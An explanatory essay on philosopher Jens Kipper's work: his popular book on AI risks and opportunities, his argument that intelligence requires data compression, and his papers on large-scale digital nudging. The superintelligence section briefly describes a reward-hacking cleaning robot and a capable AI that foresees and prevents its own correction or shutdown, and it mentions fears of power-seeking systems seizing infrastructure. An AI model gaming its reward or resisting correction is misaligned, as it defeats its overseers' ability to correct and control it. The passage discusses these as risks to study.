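# Jens Kipper on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence

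## Kipper and his 2020 book "Künstliche Intelligenz – Fluch oder Segen?"

Jens Kipper is a philosopher of mind and language at the University of Rochester who also works on artificial intelligence (AI). He received his doctorate from the University of Cologne in 2012, later taught at the University of Bielefeld, and moved to Rochester in 2019. The University of Rochester's *Jens Kipper* page now lists him as an associate professor, and he is affiliated faculty at the university's institute for data science and AI. Most of his papers are written for other philosophers, but his short German book *Künstliche Intelligenz – Fluch oder Segen?* ("Artificial Intelligence: Curse or Blessing?"), published in 2020, is for general readers.

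Much of his academic work concerns two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning that describes how objective and self-locating information fit together. He explained the distinction in an interview for the University of Rochester's *‘Filtering the patterns that matter to us’* (2019). Objective information, such as a city's geographic coordinates, is the same for everyone, while self-locating information, such as "You and I are two meters apart," is true or false depending on where the speaker stands. A self-driving car has to combine both kinds, since it receives its position from satellites but must also work out where it is relative to the cars around it.

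Kipper also has a background in applied ethics. In a 2007 article, he and medical colleagues discussed what researchers owe a volunteer whose brain scan happens to show something abnormal. They argued that a study creates no doctor–patient relationship, so volunteers must know this and agree beforehand to hearing about such findings. He also co-wrote a 2010 textbook on research ethics. Randall Curren, who chaired the Rochester department when Kipper arrived, described the philosophy of AI as a spectrum from the nature of intelligence to the technology's social and ethical effects, with Kipper working at both ends.

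### Neural networks, language models and superintelligence

For decades, programmers mostly built AI by writing rules. This worked for chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but it worked badly for recognizing faces, which small children do without effort. Kipper used this contrast in the University of Rochester interview, where he said that a face has many features and the hard part is attending to the right ones. Nobody knows how to write rules for identifying those features.

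A neural network gets round the problem by learning from examples. It is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical settings, called weights, and it consists of simple units, each of which takes some numbers and turns them into one:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$ values are the inputs (the brightness of points in a photograph, say), the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is another adjustable number, and $f$ is a fixed function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Units feed into other units, layer after layer. To train the network, engineers give it a photograph with a known label, measure how far its output is from that label, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with a very large number of photographs. The trained network can recognize faces, but no engineer has written a rule for doing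 so, and it is difficult to work one out from the finished weights.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the words so far. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. With further training the model becomes a chatbot, and with access to tools such as a web browser it becomes an AI agent, which carries out tasks. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models famous, came out in late 2022, more than two and a half years after Kipper's book.

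A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The term doesn't specify how the system works, whether it is conscious or what its goals are, and much of the argument about its dangers depends on those goals.

### The book and its thesis

Kipper (2020) wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz* for readers with no training in philosophy or computer science. The book has 95 small pages and a glossary, and is part of the series #philosophieorientiert. Its publisher, J.B. Metzler, classes it as popular science and recommends it as an aid to forming an opinion. After an introduction and a chapter on what AI is, how it works and what it can do, later chapters cover risks and opportunities, values and biases; the end of work and its consequences; superintelligence and "Wertharmonie" (harmony of values); and the digitization of the mind and the future of humanity.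 Two short chapters draw conclusions. Apart from the book itself, Metzler provides a description, the table of contents and abstracts of the first two chapters. These show the thesis and the order of topics, but not Kipper's detailed arguments about weapons, work or superintelligence, or his conditions for a good outcome.

Kipper argues that the development of AI will bring great social upheavals, and that whether they are welcome depends on things people can influence. He promises to explain what a good outcome depends on and how to steer the changes towards it. On his website he is a little more confident about the steering, writing that the book shows how "we" can shape these upheavals positively. His answer to the question in the title is therefore that AI is not yet a curse or a blessing, and could become either depending on what people do.

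This position commits Kipper to two disputed claims. The first is that the upheavals will be large. Someone who thinks AI will change working life about as much as earlier office software did has no reason to accept this. The second is that people will be able to steer these upheavals, which a pessimist about competition between states, or about superintelligence, will deny. If the pessimist is right, a list of conditions for a good outcome may be correct but of little use.

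The book seems to have drawn little attention from other scholars. Kipper's list of publications includes D. Gene Witmer's review of his 2012 book on conceptual analysis, published in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, but no reviews of this one. That is not unusual for a short introduction in German, and we can infer little from it about the quality of the arguments. The objections below therefore come mostly from people who were not writing about Kipper.

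### What counts as artificial intelligence

The opening chapter, Kipper's *Einleitung* (2020), starts with the claim that AI has already changed everyday life. His examples are navigation systems, the assistance systems in cars, aircraft and ships, and the household robots and thermostats in millions of homes. Metzler's description adds that AI often works out of sight. These deliberately ordinary examples show that AI is widespread, but not that it will cause upheaval, since millions of homes can have a smart thermostat without society changing much. To show that, Kipper needs a further premise about how much more capable such systems will become.

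In *Was KI ist, wie sie funktioniert und was sie kann* (2020), Kipper says it is comparatively easy to explain how artificial intelligence differs from natural intelligence. Natural intelligences are intelligent life forms that arose through natural processes, above all natural selection. An AI is an intelligent system created by a natural intelligence, such as a human being, or by another AI.

Kipper's definition distinguishes artificial intelligence from other intelligence only by its origin. It sets no condition on what a system consists of or how it works, so a chess program with handwritten rules and a neural network both qualify, provided they are intelligent. On this definition, an artificial intelligence is intelligent in the full sense and not a mere imitation, just as an artificial lake is a real lake.

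The last clause of his definition, about AIs that other AIs create, matters later in the book. A well-known argument for expecting superintelligence begins with this possibility. If people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still, and ability might then rise much faster than human engineers could have raised it. The definition doesn't commit Kipper to this argument, but under it the later systems in such a chain would still count as AI, although no human designed them.

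Some cases are hard to classify under Kipper's definition. Breeders made the border collie by deciding which dogs would mate, so it is hard to say whether natural processes produced its intelligence or people created it. A computer copy of a particular person's brain would be harder still. Engineers would have created the copy, so it counts as an AI under Kipper's wording, yet evolution and a human life would have shaped nearly everything about how it thinks. This example is relevant to his book, which has a chapter on digitizing the mind. Still, most definitions have borderline cases, and this one clearly distinguishes ordinary AI, such as a navigation system, from products of natural selection.

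The more serious gap is that the definition leaves "intelligent" unexplained. That is acceptable for separating artificial from natural intelligence, but the thermostats raise the question of how little a system can do and still count as intelligent. Kipper takes up that question in a separate paper, where he argues that intelligence requires data compression.

### Weapons, medicine and science

According to Metzler's description, AI will affect weapons systems, medicine and science, and working life. Comparing weapons with medicine makes the conditional answer plausible. A network that finds tumours on a scan and one that finds vehicles in drone pictures can have much the same design, and engineers can train both by the method described above. The networks differ in their training examples and in what people do with the results. Whether image recognition is a curse or a blessing therefore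 depends on who uses it and for what.

This reasoning is right but incomplete, as weapons also show. If one state fields weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, its rivals have a reason to do the same, because the side that waits for approval may lose. Each government might build such weapons even if it would prefer that nobody had them. One user's good intentions don't help much here. If "we" are to steer the outcome, "we" has to mean states acting together through agreements they can check and enforce, and such agreements are hard to get. Medicine is easier in this respect, because a hospital that carefully tests a diagnostic program before using it doesn't become vulnerable to other hospitals.

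The chapter title also mentions biases. Kipper had warned in 2019 that networks pick up racial and gender bias from their training data, perhaps without anyone noticing. The difficulty here is ignorance, not competition as with weapons, because a society can't correct a harm it hasn't seen. Steering AI therefore requires people who look for such harms and have access to the systems.

### The end of work

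Kipper calls his fourth chapter "Das Ende der Arbeit und die Folgen" (the end of work and its consequences). As a forecast, the phrase is too vague to check because it gives no date or number. The employment figures of 2026 cannot confirm or refute it, since it is consistent with both a fall in employment and a stable labour market that is still some years from the change.

Economists have objected to warnings of mass unemployment. *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, a German article on digitization and employment, calls them clearly exaggerated and gives four reasons, some more durable than others.

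According to the article, people often overestimate what technology can automate. This is a sound warning against concluding from one demonstration that a whole occupation can be automated, since most jobs combine many tasks and a machine that does one of them has not replaced the worker. But the judgement applies to the technology of a given moment and has to be made again for each new generation of systems. The article also points out that firms don't automate everything they could. That is true, and it explains why effects on employment can lag years behind a technical advance. But the lag doesn't limit how far automation can eventually go, because if the machine becomes cheap and reliable enough, firms that hold back will face competitors that use it.

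The two remaining reasons are more fundamental. Humans and machines keep dividing work in new ways, so a worker who loses one task moves to another. Automation also has compensating effects that counteract the original displacement. For example, cheaper production can lower prices, and customers can then buy more of the product or spend the savings elsewhere, which creates demand for labour. Both mechanisms require that people still do some things better or more cheaply than machines, which is the case as long as AI has large gaps in its abilities. A superintelligence would by definition exceed people in nearly every intellectual task. New demand for intellectual work might then be met with more computers, and human work would survive mainly where it is physical, where customers want a person, or where the law requires one.

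So the underlying disagreement is about how general AI will become, and the chapter on work depends more on the chapter on superintelligence than the order of the book suggests. Past evidence favors the economists, because the mechanisms they describe have operated through earlier waves of automation. But that evidence can't show whether AI will stay similar enough to earlier machines for the same mechanisms to apply.

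Kipper's thesis is weaker than the chapter title, though, because great social upheaval doesn't require work to end. It would be enough if millions of people had to change occupation within a decade, or if pay collapsed for office work but held up for plumbing. Either is compatible with all four of the economists' reasons. The end of work would not have to be a curse either, since machines would still produce the goods. Most people now get their income by working, so whether they lived well without jobs would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed and shared what the machines produced. This is perhaps the clearest case for a conditional answer, because the same technical change could lead to general leisure or to mass poverty.

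### Superintelligence and the harmony of values

When Kipper gave superintelligence its own chapter, it was still a specialist topic. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe how the debate has since moved from experts and science fiction to the forefront of public discussion. They examine the positions of people who see AI as a potentially autonomous agent and fear that power-seeking systems could take control of critical infrastructure or even of humanity.

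In an interview with ZVKI, a German centre for trustworthy AI, the political scientist Andreas Jungherr complained that reporting since the launch of ChatGPT had dwelt on tales of superintelligence and human-like machines. He said that both have a tradition in AI but don't belong in the debate, and that they have drawn attention away from questions that matter for how people live together. This may well be a fair criticism of newspapers, but it is about emphasis and gives no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible. It also counts less against a book like Kipper's, which devotes one of its eight chapters to superintelligence and covers bias and employment first.

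The uncommon German word "Wertharmonie" appears next to superintelligence, so it most likely refers to value alignment, the task of making an AI's goals agree with human values. This task is necessary because engineers train neural networks by adjusting their weights to score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what people want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to clean, but it might also learn to push the dirt under the carpet or face the wall. The owner of a weak system would notice and correct the fault. A system far more capable than its owners could foresee the correction and prevent it, even without hating humans, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls plenty of resources.

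If harmony of values is the remedy, the obvious worry is that we can't achieve it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss what they call the alignment survival story, in which AI systems become extremely powerful but don't destroy humanity, because people succeed in aligning them with human values. They raise several challenges to its viability, including that AIs will form goals that conflict with human goals. Anyone who relies on alignment then has to explain why such conflicts won't arise or why people would win them, though a challenge of this sort doesn't prove that alignment will fail.

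In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it were willing to follow instructions. He sets aside the question of whether it would be willing, which he considers important but well studied. He compares humans instructing a superintelligence to ants commanding humans. The ants might order people to bring sugar, but they could hardly give sensible orders about medicine or law, because they have no idea that such things exist.

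This objection may be less damaging to Kipper's position than it looks, because harmony of values is a different goal from obedience. A machine with the right values would not need precise orders. But someone has to decide which values are right, and people disagree about that, both between countries and within families. A machine in harmony with one group's values could be disastrous for another.

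The idea of steering AI is also harder to apply to superintelligence than to work or medicine. A government that handles unemployment badly can change its policy after the next election, but a society that built a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not get a second attempt. It would have to do the steering beforehand, with only indirect evidence about a kind of system nobody has yet seen.

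### Digitizing the mind

After discussing machines that might surpass people, Kipper considers in his sixth chapter whether people might become machines. This is usually imagined as a computer that could one day reproduce how a person's brain works in enough detail to think and remember as that person does. If this worked, would the person have survived, or would there just be a very good copy?

Kipper had asked a related question, "Muss ich ein Mensch sein?" ("Must I be a human?"), in the title of a 2016 essay, and one of his academic papers suggests why it is so hard to settle. He observes there that in the vast majority of imagined cases about personal identity, people can coherently conceive of the person in the story either as the same person or as someone else. He explains this by the concept of personal identity, on which mental substances, something like souls, are what makes a person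 the same over time if they exist, but there can still be persons if they don't. Someone who doesn't know whether such substances exist can therefore imagine either outcome.

For a digitized mind, this means that a person can picture waking up inside the computer, but can just as well picture a stranger waking up there with all the same memories, so neither picture is evidence of who would wake up. Kipper concludes that his finding casts doubt on how philosophers usually set up thought experiments about identity. The same doubt applies to deciding whether to have one's mind digitized by imagining what it would be like.

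## Why Kipper thinks intelligence requires data compression

Kipper's definition of AI doesn't explain what makes a system intelligent. Kipper (2021) gives part of an answer in *Intuition, intelligence, data compression*, arguing that nothing can be intelligent without compressing data. Compressing data means using its patterns to represent it in less space, as when someone replaces a row of a thousand zeros with the instruction "write a thousand zeros". The paper appeared online in the philosophy journal Synthese in 2019 and in print in 2021. Its abstract outlines the argument. The numerical examples below are not Kipper's.

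### Value functions and intuition

Kipper treats board games such as chess and Go as a paradigm of problem solving, and the programs that play them as a model of human cognition. These programs have two basic components, a value function and a search function. The value function scores a position without looking ahead. A crude one for chess gives a pawn one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, then subtracts the opponent's total from the program's. The search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and applies the value function to the positions where it stops.

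Suppose a program can either capture a pawn or castle. If it captures, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions with scores of +3 and −5. If it castles, the replies lead to +1 and 0. The search function takes the lower score for each move, because a good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Capturing is worth −5 and castling 0, so the program castles. The better the value function, the less searching the program needs, and with a perfect one it would only have to compare the positions one move ahead.

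According to Kipper, value functions play the same role as intuition does in people and work in essentially the same way. A strong chess player often sees at a glance that White is better, before working out any line. *Intuition in chess* tested how well 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class, evaluated positions that they saw only briefly. Better players made smaller errors, and skill accounted for 44% of the variation in error. So people seem to have something that scores a whole position quickly and improves with expertise. It is harder to establish whether this works like a value function, since two systems can reach similar scores by different means. The comparison is more plausible for a neural network, which learns to score positions from examples, than for a program that counts pieces.

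### The paradox of the lookup table

A lookup table is a stored list that gives an answer for each possible input, with no further computation. *Chess AI* (2021) describes how one could in principle make a perfect table for chess. It starts with finished games, works out the best decision one step earlier, and continues backwards until every position has a best move. In symbols, the value of a position $s$ is

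$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of making move $a$ and playing perfectly afterwards. A list of $V$ for every position would be a lookup table and also a perfect value function.

An ordinary value function also takes in a position and gives out a score, but the score is often wrong. Kipper concludes that using one is just a simpler and less accurate form of relying on a lookup table. This creates a paradox if intuition works like a value function. People usually regard relying on intuition as a sign of intelligence, yet it would be an inferior version of using a lookup table, which they don't regard as intelligent.

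Kipper keeps the ordinary judgments that intuition is intelligent and that the table is not, though one could avoid the problem by rejecting either. He adds a condition for intelligence that is related to data compression. Under this condition, intuition can be highly intelligent despite its mistakes, and more so than a perfectly accurate table, which can be unintelligent.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the difference. Play can produce 5,478 positions, of which 4,520 are unfinished. A complete table lists each unfinished position with a best move. Two bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1) can record whether a square is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so nine squares take 18 bits, and four more bits can identify the square to play. The table therefore takes 4,520 × 22 = 99,440 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. A player can do without it by following five rules:

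1. Complete a line of three if you can.
2. Otherwise, block a line that your opponent could complete.
3. Otherwise, make two threats at once if you can.
4. Otherwise, if your opponent could make two threats at once next turn, choose a move that prevents this, even after any reply you force.
5. Otherwise, take the centre, or else a corner, or else a side.

A player who follows these rules from the start never loses, and neither does one who uses the table. But the rules take up fewer than 350 characters, about one thirty-fifth of the table's size. A program would need extra space to define lines and threats, but it would still save a lot of space because each rule covers many positions.

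The table can itself be compressed. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the best play, so one entry can stand for up to eight positions. This reduces the table to 627 entries, or less than 2 kilobytes. The difference between a table and a set of rules is therefore one of degree, so Kipper's condition must either set a threshold for compression or allow for degrees of intelligence.

For larger games, the table would be too big to store. Programmers have made complete tables for chess endings with up to seven pieces, and these fill many terabytes. The full game of chess has between $10^{44}$ and $10^{45}$ positions, and a table that used one carbon atom for each would weigh roughly ten million billion tonnes. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

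### Limited resources

These numbers support Kipper's empirical argument. He says that any system with limited resources must compress data to solve complex problems, and that this includes all cognitive systems. A chess player can't have a separate answer ready for every position, so whatever lets them respond sensibly to a new one must cover many positions.

The argument is convincing about actual minds, but it can't establish by itself that compression is part of what intelligence is. Every animal that thinks also needs oxygen, but that doesn't make oxygen part of what intelligence is. To support the stronger claim, Kipper needs the paradox and the judgment that a lookup table would not be intelligent even if there were unlimited room to store it.

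Time is limited too, not just storage. A program a few pages long could encode the rules of chess and search every possible game to the end. It would play perfectly and be far smaller than the perfect table, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its opening move. So intuition is impressive for its speed as well as its compactness.

It is also unclear how tight the limits on storage are. Schmidhuber, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), estimates that half the brain's capacity could hold a lifetime of sensory input at a rate comparable to a film of reasonable resolution. He still recommends compressing it, because the compressed version is a simplifying explanation of the data. If his estimate is right, people don't have to compress their experience to keep it. Kipper's argument would still hold, because storing a response to every situation a person might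 face is much harder than storing everything that person has experienced.

Compression helps explain why computers succeeded early at chess but had trouble with faces, a contrast Kipper drew in the University of Rochester interview. He said that the senses take in huge amounts of information every second, much of it unimportant, and that people have evolved to be particularly good at compressing it. The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard fits into 32 bytes, and any piece might matter. A colour photograph with a million points takes up three million bytes, and most of the variation comes from lighting, angle and background rather than from whose face it is. The computer that won in 1997 could make up for the weaknesses of its value function by searching about 200 million positions a second, but searching ahead doesn't help a computer recognise a face.

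### Could a perfect lookup table be intelligent after all?

The best-known argument that it couldn't comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large team could in principle list all those in which one party always responds sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. It does the same for each later sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would never give a foolish reply.

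Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Kipper also judges the process as well as the performance, because two systems can play identical games while only one of them compresses data. But they give different reasons why the table isn't intelligent. Block says that his machine only echoes the intelligence of its programmers, like a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. This explanation doesn't work for noughts and crosses, where a simple program can fill in the whole table by working backwards, without anyone having to think of a clever move. Kipper's condition still applies, because it concerns how the answers are stored, regardless of who or what produced them. It might also help explain what Block meant when he wrote that his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing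 that intelligence needs, which he wished he could say more about.

Ben-Yami, however, argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that Block's machine fails because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One possible difference in behaviour is that a machine with old recordings can't discuss the latest news, but Block had already replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

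Someone who cares only about performance could also insist that the perfect table is intelligent, since it answers every question correctly. The best reply is that it can't do anything outside its list. If the players switch to a four-by-four board where four in a row wins, the old table is useless, but completing lines, blocking them and making double threats are still good ideas. Compression matters here because a pattern that covers many known cases may also cover new ones. Even someone who cares only about performance therefore has some reason to care about compression, provided that performance includes coping with changed tasks.

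Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns a similar thought into a measure, the "intelligence density" of a system $S$:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, meaning outputs that don't help to predict one another, and $C$ is the length of its full description. Choi considers a version of Block's machine that handles 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary. It would need $10^{400}$ entries and about $10^{403}$ bits, so its density would be about $10^{-400}$. For Choi, a system knows a subject only if its description stays the same length while its independent outputs grow without limit. A short program for adding numbers of any length passes this test, but a circuit built for numbers of a fixed length doesn't, even if it never makes a mistake. The test is less useful for finite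 problems such as noughts and crosses, where the board never grows. Kipper's condition has the advantage of applying to these problems too.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Other researchers have linked intelligence to compression in ways that are easy to confuse with Kipper's. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent $\pi$ as follows:

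$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Environments with short descriptions therefore count for more. But the formula includes nothing about how the agent works internally, so an enormous lookup table that earned high rewards would count as highly intelligent. Kipper reaches the opposite conclusion about such lookup tables, which are the central case in the paper.

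The connection with compression is closer in the theory of how such an agent should predict. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, explains that the ideal method gives most weight to short programs that reproduce the observations so far. No computer can carry out this method exactly, but Franz still concludes that building a general compression algorithm should be the main aim of research on general intelligence. Some researchers also use compression as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this idea from a proposal made in 1999 through to the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress text from Wikipedia.

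Kipper argues that compression is necessary for intelligence, not that it is sufficient. A program that shrinks photographs, for example, compresses data very well but isn't intelligent.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain what such programs lack. They start from a standard definition, on which a model $M$ compresses data $D$ if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

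To compress data, a model plus whatever it leaves unexplained must be shorter than the raw data. Kepler's laws compress Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets in this sense, and so does a copy of Brahe's tables in shorthand. But Kepler's laws also predict where Venus will be next. The shorthand doesn't, because it exploits patterns in the notation rather than in the planets' motion. Kipper therefore needs to specify which patterns count, presumably those that bear on the problem the system is solving.

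Queloz and Beckmann also raise a deeper worry for Kipper. They argue that understanding a subject consists in having a model of how its parts fit together, and that compression is only the "shadow" of such a model. If the same is true of intelligence, compression could be a reliable sign of intelligence, present in every intelligent system, without being part of what makes a system intelligent.

### Language models as compressors

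If a language model gives the next piece of text a probability $p$, a coding program can store that piece in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A piece with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files, and according to *Know Your Limits* (2025), large language models are by far the most effective text compressors available.

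Language models also seem to become more capable as they compress better. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites measurements across many models in which the relation is nearly linear, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds that the tests covered knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. One would expect this if Kipper is right, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger models with more training data tend to improve at everything, and no comparison among language models can show that intelligence without compression is impossible.

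The relation is also less reliable in the other direction. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) notes that language models built from ordinary compression programs predict text rather badly. Its main theorem is, roughly, that good language models are equivalent to good compressors of a special kind, called monotone compressors. So being good at compression in general isn't enough even for predicting text, which is another reason to prefer Kipper's modest claim to the slogan that intelligence is compression.

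A language model can't hold a complete copy of its training text. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, while 15 trillion pieces of text, at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes. A sceptic might still suspect that the model is a lookup table that stores many answers and has no general method. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 12.

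*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorized sums, then learned a general method for calculating them, and finally dropped the memorized answers. Large models, however, keep some of what they memorize. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a passage as memorized if a prompt shorter than the passage can make the model reproduce it exactly. By this measure, bigger models memorize more. The same model can therefore use a general method for one question and a stored answer for another.

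If Kipper is right, a good test score doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent, since the answers might have been in its training data. Testers have to give it new problems or examine how it works. But his condition doesn't favor brains over computers, and a neural network that compresses data in the right way could meet it as well as a person does.

A thermostat also meets the compression requirement, though trivially, because the rule "turn on the heating below 20 degrees" replaces a long list of temperatures and responses. Compression is only a necessary condition for intelligence, so meeting it doesn't make the thermostat intelligent, but excluding the thermostat would require another condition, perhaps about the difficulty of the problems it solves. Kipper may not want to exclude it, since his book includes thermostats among its examples of everyday AI.

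His argument also leaves open whether a system is conscious. A system might compress its data very well without feeling anything, or have experiences despite compressing poorly. Choi likewise treats consciousness as a separate question from intelligence. The argument also doesn't settle whether a language model means anything by the words it produces, because that depends partly on what connects words to the things they refer to.

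## Freedom, bias and responsibility: nudging, self-driving cars and medicine

Kipper's two papers on nudging are about what happens to people's freedom when others arrange their choices for them. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers a choice without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. The idea comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Digital Nudging* (Mirsch, Lehrer and Jung, 2017) uses the prominent example of a cafeteria redesigned to guide students towards a healthier diet. If the fruit is at eye level and the cake is in the corner, more students may take fruit, though the cake is still on sale at the same price.

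Thaler and Sunstein call their programme "libertarian paternalism". It is paternalist because the designer steers people towards what is good for them, and libertarian because they can still choose otherwise.

### Are nudges harmless because people can resist them?

In *Irresistible Nudges, Inevitable Nudges, and the Freedom to Choose* (2021), Kipper considers two of Thaler and Sunstein's arguments that nudges can have only minor effects on freedom and autonomy. (Roughly, freedom concerns what a person is able to do, and autonomy concerns whether she governs her own choices.) The first argument is that nudges are easy to resist, and the second is that some nudging is inevitable. In the abstract, Kipper says that both arguments fail and lists the factors he thinks matter. The examples and detailed objections below are not his.

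The first argument seems plausible for the cafeteria, where anyone who wants cake can walk to the corner, but the definition of a nudge doesn't guarantee that people can so readily choose otherwise. It covers which options are available and how much money or effort they take, and an option can be available and take little of either while hardly anyone chooses it. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to opt in. Opting out took only a form and a few minutes, but people evidently didn't do it readily. People also usually have to notice a nudge to resist it.

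A defender could reply that many of those employees wanted a pension but hadn't got round to the paperwork. That is probably true, and it shows that a very effective nudge needn't take away much freedom. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a related point in 1969 by describing a man who does something for his own reasons, unaware that a bystander would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. The man seems responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. So even an irresistible nudge needn't harm someone who was going to make that choice anyway. A nudge becomes a problem when it, rather than the person's own reasons, determines what she does.

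### Are nudges harmless because they are inevitable?

Sunstein (2024) makes the second argument, that people can't avoid choice architecture, however committed they are to freedom, because any store has a design and something has to be at eye level. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all nudging. But it doesn't follow that a particular nudge is inevitable, or that adding more nudges makes no difference.

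Deliberate nudges also add up in a way that accidental ones don't. Suppose a person meets $n$ small influences in a day, each of which pushes her by an amount $\delta$ towards or away from some choice. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical net effect is about

$$\delta\sqrt{n}$$

If one designer lines up all $n$ influences, their combined effect is $n\delta$. With 300 influences, that is 300$\delta$, compared with about 17$\delta$ if their directions are random. Real surroundings aren't random. Supermarkets, for example, put sweets beside the till on purpose. So some of the influences people call inevitable are already somebody's policy, and somebody could change them.

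Sunstein's example of satellite navigation is a better defence. He says it promotes human agency because it makes life easier to navigate. This seems right because the driver picks the destination. But she would have reason to complain if the device routed her past certain shops without telling her that they had paid for it.

Kipper treats the loss of freedom as a matter of degree. He asks what happens as better information technology makes nudges stronger, more frequent and more closely tailored to each person, and extends them to more people. It is easy to see why the first three changes would matter, but harder to see why the fourth would, since my choice doesn't obviously become less free when a stranger is nudged too. One possible reason is that my options depend on what other people do. If nearly everyone I know has moved to one messaging service, I can still refuse to join, but I would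 lose my friends' company.

### Large-scale nudging

Kipper develops the point about technology in "Nudging and Freedom: Why Scale Matters", his chapter in *Nudging Choices Through Media* (Katz, Schiepers and Floyd, 2023), a volume on computer systems that influence people without their awareness. He uses "large-scale nudging" to mean nudging that is highly individualized, highly prevalent and highly effective. He argues that digital environments are ideally suited to it, and that it could compromise people's freedom by undermining their control over their own actions.

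It helps to compare one cafeteria display with a social media feed that adapts to each user all day. Say the display changes what a customer eats at one lunch in a hundred. Over 220 working days that is about two lunches a year. Now say the feed picks the next item for a user 300 times a day, and each pick has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of changing what she does next, such as whether she keeps scrolling. The chance that at least one pick succeeds on a given day is

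$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

and over a year the feed changes her behaviour about 1,100 times. She could easily have resisted any one of these nudges. That is no help with resisting all of them.

This calculation uses only prevalence, but the feed can also find out what works on her. Campaigners already do a crude version of this when they send two versions of an email to small groups and then send the more successful one to everybody else. Skepchick's *Study* (2022) describes a political campaign that found, without needing a theory of why, that people gave more money when the email was hideously designed, with about ten fonts and garish colours. A feed can run such tests on a single person, and as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out in *Technology autonomy and manipulation*, someone who knows a person's habits, finances and health also knows when she is most susceptible. Information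 technology makes it easy to collect that knowledge about everyone.

Users can lose control in this sense without being forced to do anything. If someone opens an app to answer a message and puts it down forty minutes later, annoyed with herself, how she spent that time depended more on the operator's aims than on her own. The obvious objection to Kipper is that she can delete the app. But if such nudges are highly prevalent, as his definition requires, the next app has them too, and so might the website where she pays her taxes.

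A harder objection is that the feed might steer her towards good habits, such as sleep and exercise. Kipper claims only that large-scale nudging has the *potential* to compromise freedom, so he can accept that some of it would do her good. But if her good habits depend on a company's settings, she will keep them only as long as the company wants her to.

### What could be done about it

Kipper ends the chapter by sketching how to avoid both the development and the use of such nudges. The aim is quite demanding because it includes development. A rule against misuse alone would leave the technology in place for the next owner or government.

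Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, is less worried about nudging, at least by governments. He argues that it needn't let some people impose their will on others if it is suitably transparent and democratically controlled. This works well for a pension default, which a parliament can debate and a newspaper can explain. It is harder to see how a feed could be transparent when it shows every user something different and changes by the hour. Even if the platform published its general method, a user wouldn't know how it had affected her.

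The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a third approach by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This addresses individualization directly, but platforms can keep the profiled version as the default, and the pension study suggests that few people will switch.

### How effective are nudges really?

All of this matters much less if nudges barely work. A January 2022 press release, *Inciting instead of coercing* (2022), announced that nudges had proved effective. The study behind it, by Mertens and colleagues in the journal PNAS, combined more than 200 earlier studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

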